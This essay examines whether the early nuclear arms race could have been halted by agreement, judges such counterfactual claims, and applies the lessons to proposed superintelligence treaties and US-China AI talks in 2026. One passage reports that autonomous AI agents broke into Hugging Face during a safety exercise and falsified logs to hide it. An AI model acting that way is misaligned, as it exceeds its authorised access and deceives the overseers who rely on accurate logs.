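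If Evangelista is right, Washington would have refused any deal in 1955, whatever Khrushchev wanted. His explanation fits the American record better than Larson's does. Eisenhower's defense policy depended on nuclear weapons, and his officials rejected even a test ban, which needed less trust than most agreements. But mistrust was surely one reason they preferred to keep arming. Almost a year after the armistice in Korea, a NATO (1954) report found no sign of Soviet "softening" on any matter of substance.

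Evangelista's evidence also does not show whether the Soviets would have kept a treaty. The two sides were close on the main terms but had not solved the problem of verification. In their own proposal, the Soviets admitted that a government could hide bombs or secretly make more without inspectors finding out. By 1955 both countries had been producing plutonium and enriched uranium for years, and neither could have proved that it had handed over everything. A total ban would have been much harder to check than in 1946, when there was little material to account for. Limits on tests or on the size of forces were more realistic, but nobody seriously negotiated them separately.

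Bundy criticizes Eisenhower for offering the wrong things. According to The New York Review of Books, he thinks the missed opportunities of Eisenhower's first term were largely in arms control. He points out that Atoms for Peace did not address the Soviet wish to limit the number and use of weapons, and that Open Skies gave Moscow nothing to balance what it would lose through inspection. He also criticizes Eisenhower for speeding up work on ballistic missiles without seriously considering a negotiated ban. Neither country had an intercontinental missile yet, so a ban would have been another preventive agreement, and outsiders might have detected the flight tests that long-range missiles need.

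All of this supports the claim that alternatives went unexplored. Bundy's criticism of Atoms for Peace and Open Skies is convincing because the terms of both proposals gave the Soviets reasons to refuse. But it does not show that the Soviets would have accepted a better proposal.

The historian Kenneth Osgood doubts Eisenhower's intentions more strongly, and stresses how much Eisenhower's government used peace proposals as propaganda. He and Klaus Larres edited *The Cold War after Stalin's Death: A Missed Opportunity for Peace?* (2006), whose contributors disagree about the answer to the question in its subtitle. That question is much broader than nuclear limits, so a yes or no would not settle whether the two governments could have limited their weapons.

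Zubok emphasizes the limits on what the new Soviet leaders could do. He and Smirnov describe how the rivals to succeed Stalin used nuclear policy against each other. Khrushchev sided with Molotov to bring down Malenkov, then turned on Molotov for being too rigid. During this struggle, anyone who seemed ready to make concessions gave his rivals a way to attack him. Khrushchev told the Central Committee in 1955 that when Churchill was pressing for a summit in 1953, he had feared that Malenkov would "get frightened and surrender" in a face-to-face meeting.

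This is a strong objection to the idea that the West should have rushed to negotiate with Malenkov in 1953 or 1954, because he might have signed something his colleagues would not have kept. It is weaker for the summer of 1955, when Khrushchev was clearly the leading figure and the Soviets had made a detailed proposal. By then, the political obstacles in Moscow were shrinking, but American officials were deciding they did not want an agreement.

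### What the two sides understood by 1955

The leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France met at Geneva in July 1955, the first such summit since Potsdam. They reached no major agreement, but Holloway thinks the meeting helped to establish "common knowledge" among the leaders of the nuclear powers that nuclear war was unacceptable. By the mid-1950s, each of them understood this, knew that the others understood it too, and so on.

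Eisenhower had come to Geneva determined to make the danger clear. He told the Soviet leaders over dinner that a major war would destroy the Northern Hemisphere because the winds would carry the fallout. In a private talk with Marshal Georgi Zhukov, the Soviet defense minister, he said that not even scientists knew what would happen if 200 hydrogen bombs exploded in a month. Zhukov needed little persuading. The previous September he had supervised an exercise in which an aircraft dropped an atomic bomb and 44,000 soldiers then fought a mock battle at the site. He told Eisenhower that he personally favored getting rid of nuclear weapons. Khrushchev later recalled going home encouraged because he had realized that his enemies probably feared the Soviet Union as much as it feared them.

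The leaders had learned about the danger mostly from the weapons themselves. In 1950, according to Holloway, military planners in both countries still expected a long war that atomic bombs would not decide. The hydrogen bomb tests changed this. A report on the Mike test troubled Eisenhower even before he took office. In *Prime Minister Churchill to President Eisenhower*, Churchill described the age that began with the Soviet atomic bomb as a "brief tremendous phase" that was already over. After reading about Mike, he had learned that four or five of the latest bombs could kill several million people in London. Anthony Eden, who succeeded Churchill and represented Britain at Geneva, thought nobody there wanted war and credited the deterrent power of thermonuclear weapons.

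The Geneva summit probably made each side more confident that the other also feared nuclear war. The leaders already had this fear, but tests could not show them whether their opponents shared it, and Malenkov's public retreat had made the Soviet position harder to judge. At Geneva they could watch one another talk about the subject, and they came away reassured.

This is a problem for people who regret that nobody banned the hydrogen bomb in 1950, because if a ban had held, leaders might have believed for longer that a country could fight a nuclear war and survive. Larger stockpiles of powerful fission bombs would probably have changed their minds eventually.

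The shared understanding also did not stop leaders from making nuclear threats. In March 1955, four months before Geneva, Eisenhower made clear that he was willing to use nuclear weapons if China attacked two small islands held by the government on Taiwan, and Holloway says he was not bluffing. In November 1956 Khrushchev threatened Britain and France with missile attacks over their invasion of Egypt, though he could not have carried them out.

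It did not limit the weapons either. Between 1950 and 1962, the American stockpile grew from 369 weapons to more than 27,000, and the Soviet stockpile grew from a handful to about 3,300.

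## How to judge a claim that an agreement was missed

Nobody can directly check a claim that the United States and the Soviet Union missed an agreement, because it is about something that did not happen. The historian E. H. Carr thought such claims were parlour games. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, replies that anyone who writes about causes makes them. For example, a historian who says that Baruch's veto clause wrecked the talks of 1946 is also saying that they would have gone better without it.

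### Standards for counterfactuals

In 1996 Tetlock and Belkin, a psychologist and a political scientist, proposed criteria for telling plausible counterfactuals from implausible ones. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, revised their list, and Levy revised it again. The main standards are these:

- **Clarity.** The historian should say exactly what changes, what follows, and how one leads to the other. "The arms race could have been stopped" fails this test because it doesn't say which weapons, when, or for how long.
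- **Minimal rewrite.** The starting change should alter as little of the real past as possible. A failed assassination is a good candidate. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 is a poor one, because whatever made it democratic would have changed so much else.
- **Cotenability.** The assumptions that connect the change to its result must be consistent with the change and with one another. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that without railroads, Americans would have developed the automobile sooner. A critic objected that people who could build automobiles could also have built railroads.
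- **Support from elsewhere.** The supposed cause should rest on theory or evidence that also holds in other cases. Levy gives theory a central role, while Lebow doubts that international relations has any theories solid enough to lean on.
- **Short range.** A prediction about the following months deserves more trust than one about the following decades.
- **Redirecting events.** The historian should ask whether something later would have pushed history back onto its old course.

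Lebow warns that such standards can weed out bad counterfactuals but can't prove good ones.

Larson (1997), in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, defines a missed opportunity as a situation with at least one alternative that the parties preferred, or would have preferred, to having no agreement. This definition is close to that of an available deal, but it leaves out whether the parties would have kept their word. Stalin might have preferred Stimson's terms to no agreement because he could cheat on them. That would satisfy Larson's definition as worded, but nobody would want to call it a lost chance to stop the race.

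### Two of the standards applied to 1945 and 1949

The minimal-rewrite rule is useful for options that a government neglected, but Levy says the reason for the neglect matters. If a message failed to get through by accident, a historian can imagine it arriving while changing little else about the past. If leaders passed over an option because they expected it to cost too much or to hurt them at home, the historian also has to imagine them in a different situation.

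By this rule, a private approach to Stalin in the autumn of 1945 is a small rewrite of history. Truman told Stimson he agreed with him, and most of those who took a side in the cabinet leaned Stimson's way. The approach only requires Truman to send his ambassador to ask a question. Concluding Stimson's bargain is a much larger rewrite, because Truman would have had to persuade a hostile Senate to accept a promise that the bomb would be used only by joint consent.

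In the hydrogen bomb case, too, getting the idea to Truman was a separate problem from getting him to adopt it. Fermi and Rabi had written their idea down, but it failed to reach him partly because nobody asked them about it. A single meeting could have brought it to his attention, but persuading him to adopt it would have taken more. Bundy points out in The New York Review of Books that by then Truman and Acheson had more critics on the right than on the left. The Communists had won in China, and ten days before Truman's decision a court convicted Alger Hiss, a former State Department official, in a case about Soviet spying.

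Bundy also made a remark about Vietnam that illustrates redirecting events well. People often cite an attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965 as a cause of escalation there. Levy quotes Bundy as saying that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another such attack would soon have come along.

Several things could have broken the 1945 bargain even if it had been made. The Gouzenko spy case became public in February 1946, and the American and Soviet governments were already quarreling over Eastern Europe. An agreement without inspection would have had to survive these strains on trust, while each side wondered what the other was doing in its laboratories.

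A hydrogen bomb ban agreed early in 1950 would have come under strain from the Korean War within months. It would have had a better chance of surviving than an agreement that rested on trust alone. A strict ban might have kept Teller and Ulam from finding their design, but the Soviet government would still have had Sakharov's layered design to build if it changed its mind about the ban.

### Multiplying the chances

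A claim that an agreement was missed depends on several steps, and the chance that they all happen is the product of their individual chances. Lebow illustrates this with a story in which Mozart lives to 65 and, five steps later, Europe avoids the First World War and the Holocaust. If each step had a 50 percent chance, the chance of that ending would be about 3 percent.

The same arithmetic works for a hydrogen bomb test ban. The following numbers are illustrative. No document supports them, and each one assumes that the earlier steps have already happened:

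- Washington proposes the ban: 50 percent.
- Moscow accepts: 20 percent.
- Each side can check compliance well enough: 70 percent.
- The ban then lasts ten years: 40 percent.

Multiplying them gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.028, or just under 3 percent. Only the second number changes in the next table.

| Chance that Moscow accepts (illustrative) | Chance of a lasting ban | Chance of a lasting ban once Washington has proposed it |
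|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 7% | 14% |
| 80% | 11.2% | 22.4% |
| 100% | 14% | 28% |

The estimated chance of a lasting ban is proportional to the probability that Stalin would have accepted one, so someone who shares Sakharov's view of Stalin and someone who thinks he was open to a bargain could reach estimates that differ by a factor of sixteen. But even proof that Stalin would have accepted would raise the chance to only 14 percent, because the other steps could still have failed.

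The steps also affect one another. Suppose Washington has already decided to make an offer in 1945. Terms without inspection might have a 50 percent chance of acceptance, a 20 percent chance that anyone could check them, and a 20 percent chance of lasting. Terms with strict inspection might have chances of 5, 80 and 50 percent for the same steps. Multiplying the three chances gives 2 percent in both cases. Making an offer easier for Stalin to accept could also make it harder to check and less likely to last, and a writer who considers only whether he would have signed will miss this.

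A low probability for one path does not show that the arms race had to happen. Lebow argues that in history generally, any particular alternative is unlikely, but there are many alternatives. If each of the five episodes between 1944 and 1955 had the same illustrative 2.8 percent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would have worked would be about 13 percent. But they were not independent. Stalin would have made the Soviet decision in four of the five, and if he was determined to refuse in one, he was probably determined to refuse in the others.

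### When a small chance is worth taking

A president deciding whether to make an offer can ignore the first number, because making the offer is his own choice. He needs to multiply the chance of success once the offer is made by the value of success, then compare the result with what he will lose by trying.

Suppose, again for illustration, that a lasting ban was worth 100 units to the United States, that the drawbacks of trying for one came to 2 units, and that Soviet acceptance had a 28 percent chance of leading to a lasting ban. If Moscow had a 20 percent chance of accepting, the expected gain would be 5.6 units, and the attempt would be well worth making. At 5 percent the gain would be 1.4 units, less than the drawbacks. The break-even point is about 7 percent. Two advisers could therefore agree that Stalin would very probably refuse and still disagree about whether to ask him.

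The cost is harder to estimate. Zaidi and Dafoe describe several risks that the United States ran by discussing international control:

- **Delay.** Talks could slow the American program and let the Soviets catch up.
- **Leaked information.** The Soviets might learn how few bombs the United States had, or find out about its secret effort to buy up the world's best uranium.
- **A propaganda loss.** Talks raised public hopes, and voters might blame the government for disappointing them. This is one reason Baruch and others cared so much that any failure should look like Moscow's fault. Discussing the bomb's effects could also make Americans less willing to fight.
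- **Lost leverage and offended allies.** The bomb was less useful as a threat while its owner was offering to give it up. When Byrnes dealt directly with Moscow in December 1945, he offended the British and, still more, the French.

These risks depended on the proposal. A private question to Stalin in 1945 need not have stopped any American work or revealed any secrets. A test ban in 1950 would have risked some delay, though not a dangerous one if York's dates are right. Stimson's proposed halt in production was more dangerous, because the Soviet Union could have agreed to it and then secretly broken the agreement, which would have done much more harm than a refusal.

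Moscow faced risks too, and they were larger under plans that included inspection. Foreign inspectors could expose Soviet atomic plants to attack and weaken the government's hold on the country. The fear of an attack had some basis. Zaidi and Dafoe note that several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, argued for using force before the Soviet Union had a bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving the Soviets an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have their atomic plants bombed.

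### Offers that a cheat would not make

Trying for an agreement can also be worthwhile because of what the other government's answer reveals, but an answer reveals little if honest and dishonest governments would both give it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd models this problem in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005).

In the model, a trustworthy government would rather see both sides hold back than take advantage of the other's restraint, while an untrustworthy one prefers the reverse. Neither government knows which type the other is, so even a trustworthy one will arm if it is too worried that the other is untrustworthy.

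A simplified version with illustrative payoffs shows how much confidence a trustworthy government might need before holding back. Suppose it gets 10 if both sides hold back, 8 if it alone arms, 5 if both arm, and 0 if it holds back while the other arms. Let *t* be the chance that the other side is trustworthy and will hold back too. Holding back is worth 10*t* on average, and arming is worth 8*t* + 5(1 − *t*), so holding back is better only if *t* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. Two governments would therefore race even if both wanted restraint and each thought there was a 60 percent chance that the other did too.

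A government can get out of this trap by making a concession large enough that an untrustworthy government would be unwilling to make it, but small enough that a trustworthy one could risk it without knowing what it will get back. Kydd calls this process reassurance. Larson also recommends unilateral concessions, and adds that a series of small agreements can let each side test the other's good faith without risking much.

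Most offers of the period fail Kydd's test. The ban Gromyko proposed in 1946 would not have required the Soviet Union to give up any weapons, because it had none. Baruch's plan let the United States keep its bombs until late in the process, so a government that meant to keep its monopoly could also have proposed it.

Stalin might have learned something about American intentions from Stimson's offer, because a government that planned to coerce him with the bomb would hardly have given him a veto over its use. But the Americans would have learned very little from his acceptance, since he would have liked the terms even if he planned to cheat.

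On the hydrogen bomb, the advisers' majority came closer than Fermi and Rabi to proposing a sacrifice that would prove American sincerity, because they wanted the United States to give up the weapon without waiting for an answer. York found that the United States would have lost little by holding back, which makes the gesture safer but weaker as proof. Stalin would also have given up little by signing a ban before his designers had something to test.

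The Soviet withdrawal from Austria was the clearest case in these years of a state giving up something valuable to show its intentions, but it brought nuclear limits no closer. That is not surprising if Evangelista is right that Washington preferred to keep arming.

### What can mislead a historian

People who know how events turned out tend to think they had to turn out that way. Lebow and Tetlock tested this in experiments with foreign policy experts, asking when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had become inevitable and when every more violent outcome had become impossible. These are logically the same question, but the experts saw much more room for events to go differently when they answered the second.

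Hindsight bias is a reason to distrust claims that the arms race was bound to happen, but a vivid account of an alternative can also make that alternative seem more likely than it was. Lebow describes a study in which people read invented stories about what might happen to patients after therapy, and then rated those outcomes as more likely even though the researchers had told them the stories were hypothetical. Bundy's test ban is a similarly vivid story, with a mechanism and reasons for each side to accept. It also resembles the ban on atmospheric tests that the two countries signed in 1963. Bundy himself acknowledged that the idea was familiar to people who had lived with that treaty for almost twenty years, but had not been at all clear in 1949.

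The uneven records cause another distortion. The American files are full of memoranda from people who disagreed with the policy, while the Soviet files consist largely of orders to carry policy out. Zaidi and Dafoe say they concentrate on the United States partly because historians have written so much less about the Soviet side. As a result, American policy looks as though it could have changed, while Soviet policy looks fixed. Some of that difference was real, since Stalin tolerated much less argument, but some of it appears only because people in Moscow did not write their disagreements down.

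The table above is also misleading because it treats Moscow's willingness to make a deal as a fixed number. Lebow compares history to a spring mattress, in which pressure on one spring shifts the others. Stalin's interest in a deal could have depended on how the Americans had treated him, so the figure could differ between early 1944 and late 1945. But anyone who uses this argument has to keep their assumptions consistent. Even if American secrecy made Stalin suspicious, frankness might not have reassured him. He may have taken bad signs seriously and dismissed good ones as tricks. Sakharov thought Stalin would have dismissed American restraint in this way.

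Finally, the early arms race is only one case. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a single large shock could have changed the outcome, so they try to learn more from how people made decisions than from the failure of the talks. Comparing the episodes helps a little, because the proposals needed very different amounts of inspection. But the earlier episodes influenced the later ones. Acheson, Lilienthal and Oppenheimer had all worked on the American plan of 1946 and seen the Soviets reject it, and Bundy thought this made them wary in 1949 of seeming soft on inspection.

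### Was failure overdetermined?

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure of international control in 1945 and 1946 was overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. They don't think clearer or better-informed policymaking would have prevented it.

Their argument rests on American thinking as well as on Stalin. Many American officials wanted the bomb to protect Western Europe while the army was shrinking, and few worried about an arms race because they expected to stay ahead. In 1948, a year before the first Soviet test, Groves described the comparison between Soviet and American industry as "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". The transparency-security trade-off would have remained even if officials on both sides had been wiser.

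They list five conditions, any of which might have led to a different result, and call them distant counterfactuals:

1. The Soviet Union was willing to accept a junior position in the world. One way this might have happened, which they take from Zubok, is that Stalin died in the autumn of 1945 and more accommodating men succeeded him.
2. The two countries had fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia.
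3. They were equal in both conventional and nuclear forces, which would have made a balanced bargain easier to find.
4. Their leaders looked much further ahead, or were far more worried about a nuclear arms race.
5. The United States stopped the Soviet program by a preventive strike or by coercion.

Asking how much would have to change is a legitimate method, and Levy describes the historian Paul Schroeder using it on the First World War. But the fifth condition on the list would have prevented a race without any agreement, so it cannot count as a missed agreement. The second, third and fourth would have required changes so large that nobody could trace all their effects. Stalin's death is a small change, because a leader can die at any time, and Levy treats such deaths as good examples of a minimal rewrite of history. It might have had large effects, although his likely successors had helped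 to run the bomb program.

Lebow also urges caution about the word "overdetermined", because experts often apply it to events they had considered very unlikely beforehand, such as the end of the Cold War. Zaidi and Dafoe have a better case than most for using it, since they name separate obstacles and give evidence for each. But they also say that the obstacles were interrelated, and that the structural ones led to much of the confusion and lack of support. If so, the failure may have had fewer independent causes than it seems.

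One of the deepest causes was that the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not, which made it very hard to find an order of steps that was safe for both countries. That judgment is about 1945 and 1946. It fits the hydrogen bomb less well, because neither country had one in 1949.

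## The missed opportunity in arguments for AI treaties

Nobody has yet built artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. Some people want governments to agree on limits before anyone does, and some of them look back to the early nuclear proposals for guidance. Writers draw three lessons from that period:

- Governments must act before the weapon exists, because it will be then or never.
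- Rivals will refuse, as the Soviet Union did.
- The early proposals failed because people handled them badly, so a better-run attempt could succeed.

If the second lesson were always true, neither speed nor skill would help.

### Who uses the nuclear history

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the American atomic monopoly and the Baruch Plan in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe, who thank him for his help, studied the years 1944 to 1951 with AI and other future technologies in mind. They thought it remarkable that influential Americans had seriously considered giving up the monopoly. They argued that a technology dangerous enough to threaten everyone can make radical cooperation more feasible, but warned that support for it can be "tenuous and cynical".

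In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. The earlier works often study the 1940s, while more recent ones tend to study later developments, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Hatz finds that writers use the comparison not only to copy institutions but also to borrow vocabulary, learn what to avoid, and make bold ideas easier to discuss. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose work she covers, revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control, although they admit that it would require countries to give up a good deal of sovereignty.

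Campaigners use the history more directly. Rufo Guerreschi leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which wants a treaty between the United States and China. He describes a campaign aimed at about a dozen people who might persuade President Trump to lead the push for the treaty, and notes that the original plan reached the United Nations on the day Trump was born. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, retells the events of 1946 so that they sound like a proposal to pause AI, then reveals that they really happened.

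### Acting before the weapon exists

The Baruch Plan is an odd model for a preventive agreement, because Baruch presented it eleven months after the first atomic test. Bohr's approach in 1944 and the test ban Fermi and Rabi proposed in 1949 are closer precedents, because the first came before the atomic bomb existed and the second before the hydrogen bomb did.

Those two cases give some support to acting early. A treaty made before anyone has a weapon does not require anyone to give one up, so deciding the order of steps, a problem that damaged the 1946 talks, is much easier.

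But acting early also required leaders to worry about a danger they had never seen. Churchill dismissed the atomic bomb as just a bigger bomb, and the leaders at Geneva in 1955 had learned to fear nuclear war mostly from hydrogen bomb tests. Leaders therefore had the least reason to want an agreement when it would have been fairest, and nobody solved this problem between 1944 and 1955.

The word "never" is harder to defend. The United States and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere in 1963 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty five years later. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarizes, think the second agreement became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. These treaties did not get rid of the weapons, but countries can evidently still limit a weapon after the chance to prevent it has passed, perhaps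 for good.

Supporters of an AI treaty can reply that superintelligence would not leave time for a second attempt. In a FAR.AI talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, the speaker argued that it would threaten people everywhere no matter who built it, and that racing ahead of China might leave only a couple of months to solve the safety problems. If that is right, governments have to act before superintelligence is built. But that conclusion depends on a prediction about AI, and the nuclear record cannot support it, because the first attempts at nuclear arms control failed and there was time for others.

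A better historical argument for haste is that delay can make an agreement harder to verify, even if both sides still want it. This happened with nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1955, as stocks of bomb material grew. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe that their draft agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that progress in AI could make it less effective.

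### Whether rivals ever agree

According to the LessWrong essay, the American government was a few years ahead in 1946 and offered to put a dangerous technology under international authority, but its biggest rival blocked the plan for fear of losing its own chance at the technology. Stalin did want a bomb, so this account is accurate but incomplete. The plan would also have let the Americans keep their bombs while foreigners surveyed Soviet mines, and a government with much less interest in atomic weapons might have refused those terms too.

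Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. They warn that rivals will not regard an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. This lesson is more useful than "rivals will refuse" because someone drafting a proposal can act on it.

In several of the episodes Washington never made an offer, so the period should not be treated as a series of American offers and Soviet refusals. Stalin ruled for most of it, so even a confident judgment about him is only one observation about how rivals behave.

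The record does support pessimism in a narrower case. A government that is behind but thinks it can catch up has a strong reason to keep going. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States has an advantage in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks.

### Whether better handling would have been enough

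In *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, Guerreschi hopes to avoid the failures of 1946 through a more effective and inclusive treaty-making process. His 2024 *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence* had proposed an open assembly of governments in place of a process in which each of five powers could block the result. He also wrote that the Soviet Union had made a proposal similar to the American one. However, Gromyko's draft provided for no international authority and no inspectors.

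Zaidi and Dafoe regard the failure in 1946 as overdetermined, although they describe plenty of bad handling. Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. Truman had chosen him largely because Congress would accept him, and soon regretted the choice. Scientists who might have examined the plan critically spent much of that year fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy at home. Molotov's friendly remarks on arriving in New York in October led the Americans to expect a mild speech, and they had to scramble for a response when he attacked the plan.

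An assembly would also have done little to resolve the main difficulty in the 1946 talks, which was Soviet opposition. Most governments on the commission already supported the American plan, and the Soviet Union expected to be outvoted. Skobeltsyn, the physicist who advised its delegation, predicted that any organization in charge of atomic energy would be "in reality, probably… American". A larger body deciding by majority vote would hardly have reassured him. An AI treaty made in this way would face the same difficulty with China, and perhaps with the United States.

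The mishandling argument fits 1949 much better, because a competent staff could have brought Fermi and Rabi's idea to Truman. The episode shows campaigners for an AI treaty how easily a president may never hear of a middle course, but it doesn't show that the Soviet Union would have signed an agreement.

### Detecting a forbidden step

Aircraft could have checked a ban on hydrogen bomb tests from outside a country by collecting material the tests released. Training an AI model releases no such material, so many researchers propose monitoring computer chips instead. The most advanced models require a great deal of computing. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues argue governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. A treaty could set rules for training that uses very large amounts of computing, and inspectors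 could check the chips.

Sastry and colleagues also point out limits to the comparison with uranium. Chips are harder to find because they are not radioactive. A trained model, unlike an enriched uranium core, can also be copied. Once somebody releases its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can use the model without training one themselves.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) is cautiously optimistic that, with enough preparation, most of the foreseeable problems in checking hardware would be no worse than ones that some nuclear agreement has already overcome. This preparation includes inventing secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing private information. Baker also warns against relying on intelligence agencies to find secret facilities, which they failed to do in Iraq.

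Baker's methods depend on inspectors having access to the hardware. Chip inspection is therefore more like the plans of 1946 than the test ban, because a government has to let foreign inspectors in before they can check anything. Inspection may still be possible, since countries accepted a good deal of it in later nuclear treaties, but the early record contains no example of the Soviet Union accepting it.

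Controlling chips alone may not be enough either. Fermi and Rabi's idea, as Bundy developed it, left scientists free to work on theory. Scher and colleagues would stop any research that advances toward superintelligence or makes their agreement harder to verify, because a system that counts chips would fail if a discovery let people train dangerous models with far fewer of them. But inspectors would find it much harder to tell what researchers are thinking about than to detect an explosion. This part of the proposal is closer to what Bush and Conant wanted in 1944, which was access to every laboratory.

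AI treaties involve the same trade-off between transparency and security as nuclear arms control. The 2025 version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges the risk that verification will leak sensitive information, but argues that the agreement is still worth pursuing because a race would be more dangerous. The case for making Stalin an offer he would probably refuse rests on the same kind of reasoning.

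Inspection could also help an attacker. The *Summary* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, describes the draft's fifteen articles. One of them acknowledges a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods, such as sanctions, fail. A government that opened its data centers to inspectors and later left the agreement would have shown its rivals where to strike. Stalin had the same worry about his atomic plants. This worry may matter less today, because a very large data center is hard to hide.

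The recent treaty drafts avoid Stimson's gamble of trusting the other side first. The preamble to the treaty that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states that the treaty's stability depends on the ability to verify that everyone is complying, a view Acheson would have shared.

### Who is ahead, and who owns the technology

As far as anyone knows, neither the United States nor China has superintelligence, so their position resembles the hydrogen bomb case of 1949 more than the atomic talks of 1946. But the two countries are not equal. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in an interview that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Chinese leaders could see a halt as a way to keep China behind, while Americans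 could see it as giving up their lead. Scher and colleagues accept that giving up the American lead is a real drawback of their plan.

Spying on AI projects could do more damage than atomic spying did in the 1940s. Fuchs gave Moscow a design, but the Soviets still needed years to produce the plutonium. A thief who copied a model's weights would have the finished product and need only enough chips to run it. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord drew a related lesson from the Manhattan Project. He thinks key ideas would leak even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, and rival teams would stay close behind, so a leading country should not count on having time at the end to work on safety.

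Espionage is already part of the dispute over AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that designs many of the AI chips, resigned in the autumn of 2026 amid allegations involving a suspected Chinese spy. Bessent said the matter did not come up when the two presidents met. The Gouzenko affair suggests that such a case need not end negotiations, though it can make compromise harder once the public knows.

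Truman's government owned its atomic plants and could have closed them by order. Private companies build the leading AI models, so a president who promised a halt would first have to bind them to it. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argues that international bodies like the United Nations are often ill-suited to the direct participation of private companies, and often strongly opposed to it. Even a modest system for reporting accidents would require both governments to first make their major AI companies report serious incidents to them, according to Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy who spoke to VOA.

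### Whether leaders see a common danger

Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If leaders believed this, their situation would differ from the nuclear one. An atomic bomb mainly threatened other countries, so each government could want to be the only one that had it. AI that its makers could not control would threaten them too, so a government that understood this would not want to build it even if its rival held back.

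Many leaders do not believe that AI is so dangerous, or do not believe it yet. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that the accident risks of AI could seem subtle or even fantastic, whereas everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima. That has changed somewhat. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents, built with OpenAI models, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they were. Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports both statements, along with Trump's view that AI is "almost completely good" but has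 "some bad elements".

Shared fear might not be enough in any case, since it did not limit nuclear weapons in the years after the Geneva summit.

Several of the other differences that Zaidi and Dafoe listed also need revising:

| Difference from nuclear weapons, as they saw it in 2021 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Private companies will push AI forward whatever governments do | Companies still lead, but Washington decides which American chips Chinese buyers can have |
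| AI is more international and public than atomic work was | Less true of the best chips, which governments now guard closely |
| It is easier to enter the field | Dated for the most advanced models, which depend on scarce chips |
| Nuclear developments are easier to verify from outside | Still true; checking chips would help, but requires access |
| The strategic value of AI has no obvious upper limit | Still an open question |
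| The great powers of 1945 had more directly opposed interests than those of today | Doubtful, given the dispute over chips and the open contest for AI supremacy |

The last change makes agreement less likely than they had reason to think. The importance of chips gives inspectors something to count, but it also gives the two governments something to fight over.

### American and Chinese talks in 2026

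The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI within their trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, neither of which limits what anyone may build. They are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

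Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger for using the channel was an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Before the next summit, Bessent said the dialogue should also help the two countries share good practices for testing advanced models and keep human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

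This is closer to what Bohr wanted in 1944 than to the Baruch Plan, because rival governments are discussing a danger before either has offered terms. But Bohr hoped such talks would lead to openness about the work, and so far the two governments have moved in the opposite direction. On November 16 the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. The Chinese foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A treaty could not rely on counting the chips inside each country, because customers can rent chips abroad.

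Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, for the third time that year. Xi called for coordination against the safety risks of AI and said it must always remain under human control. Trump told the regional summit there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The next day Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI.

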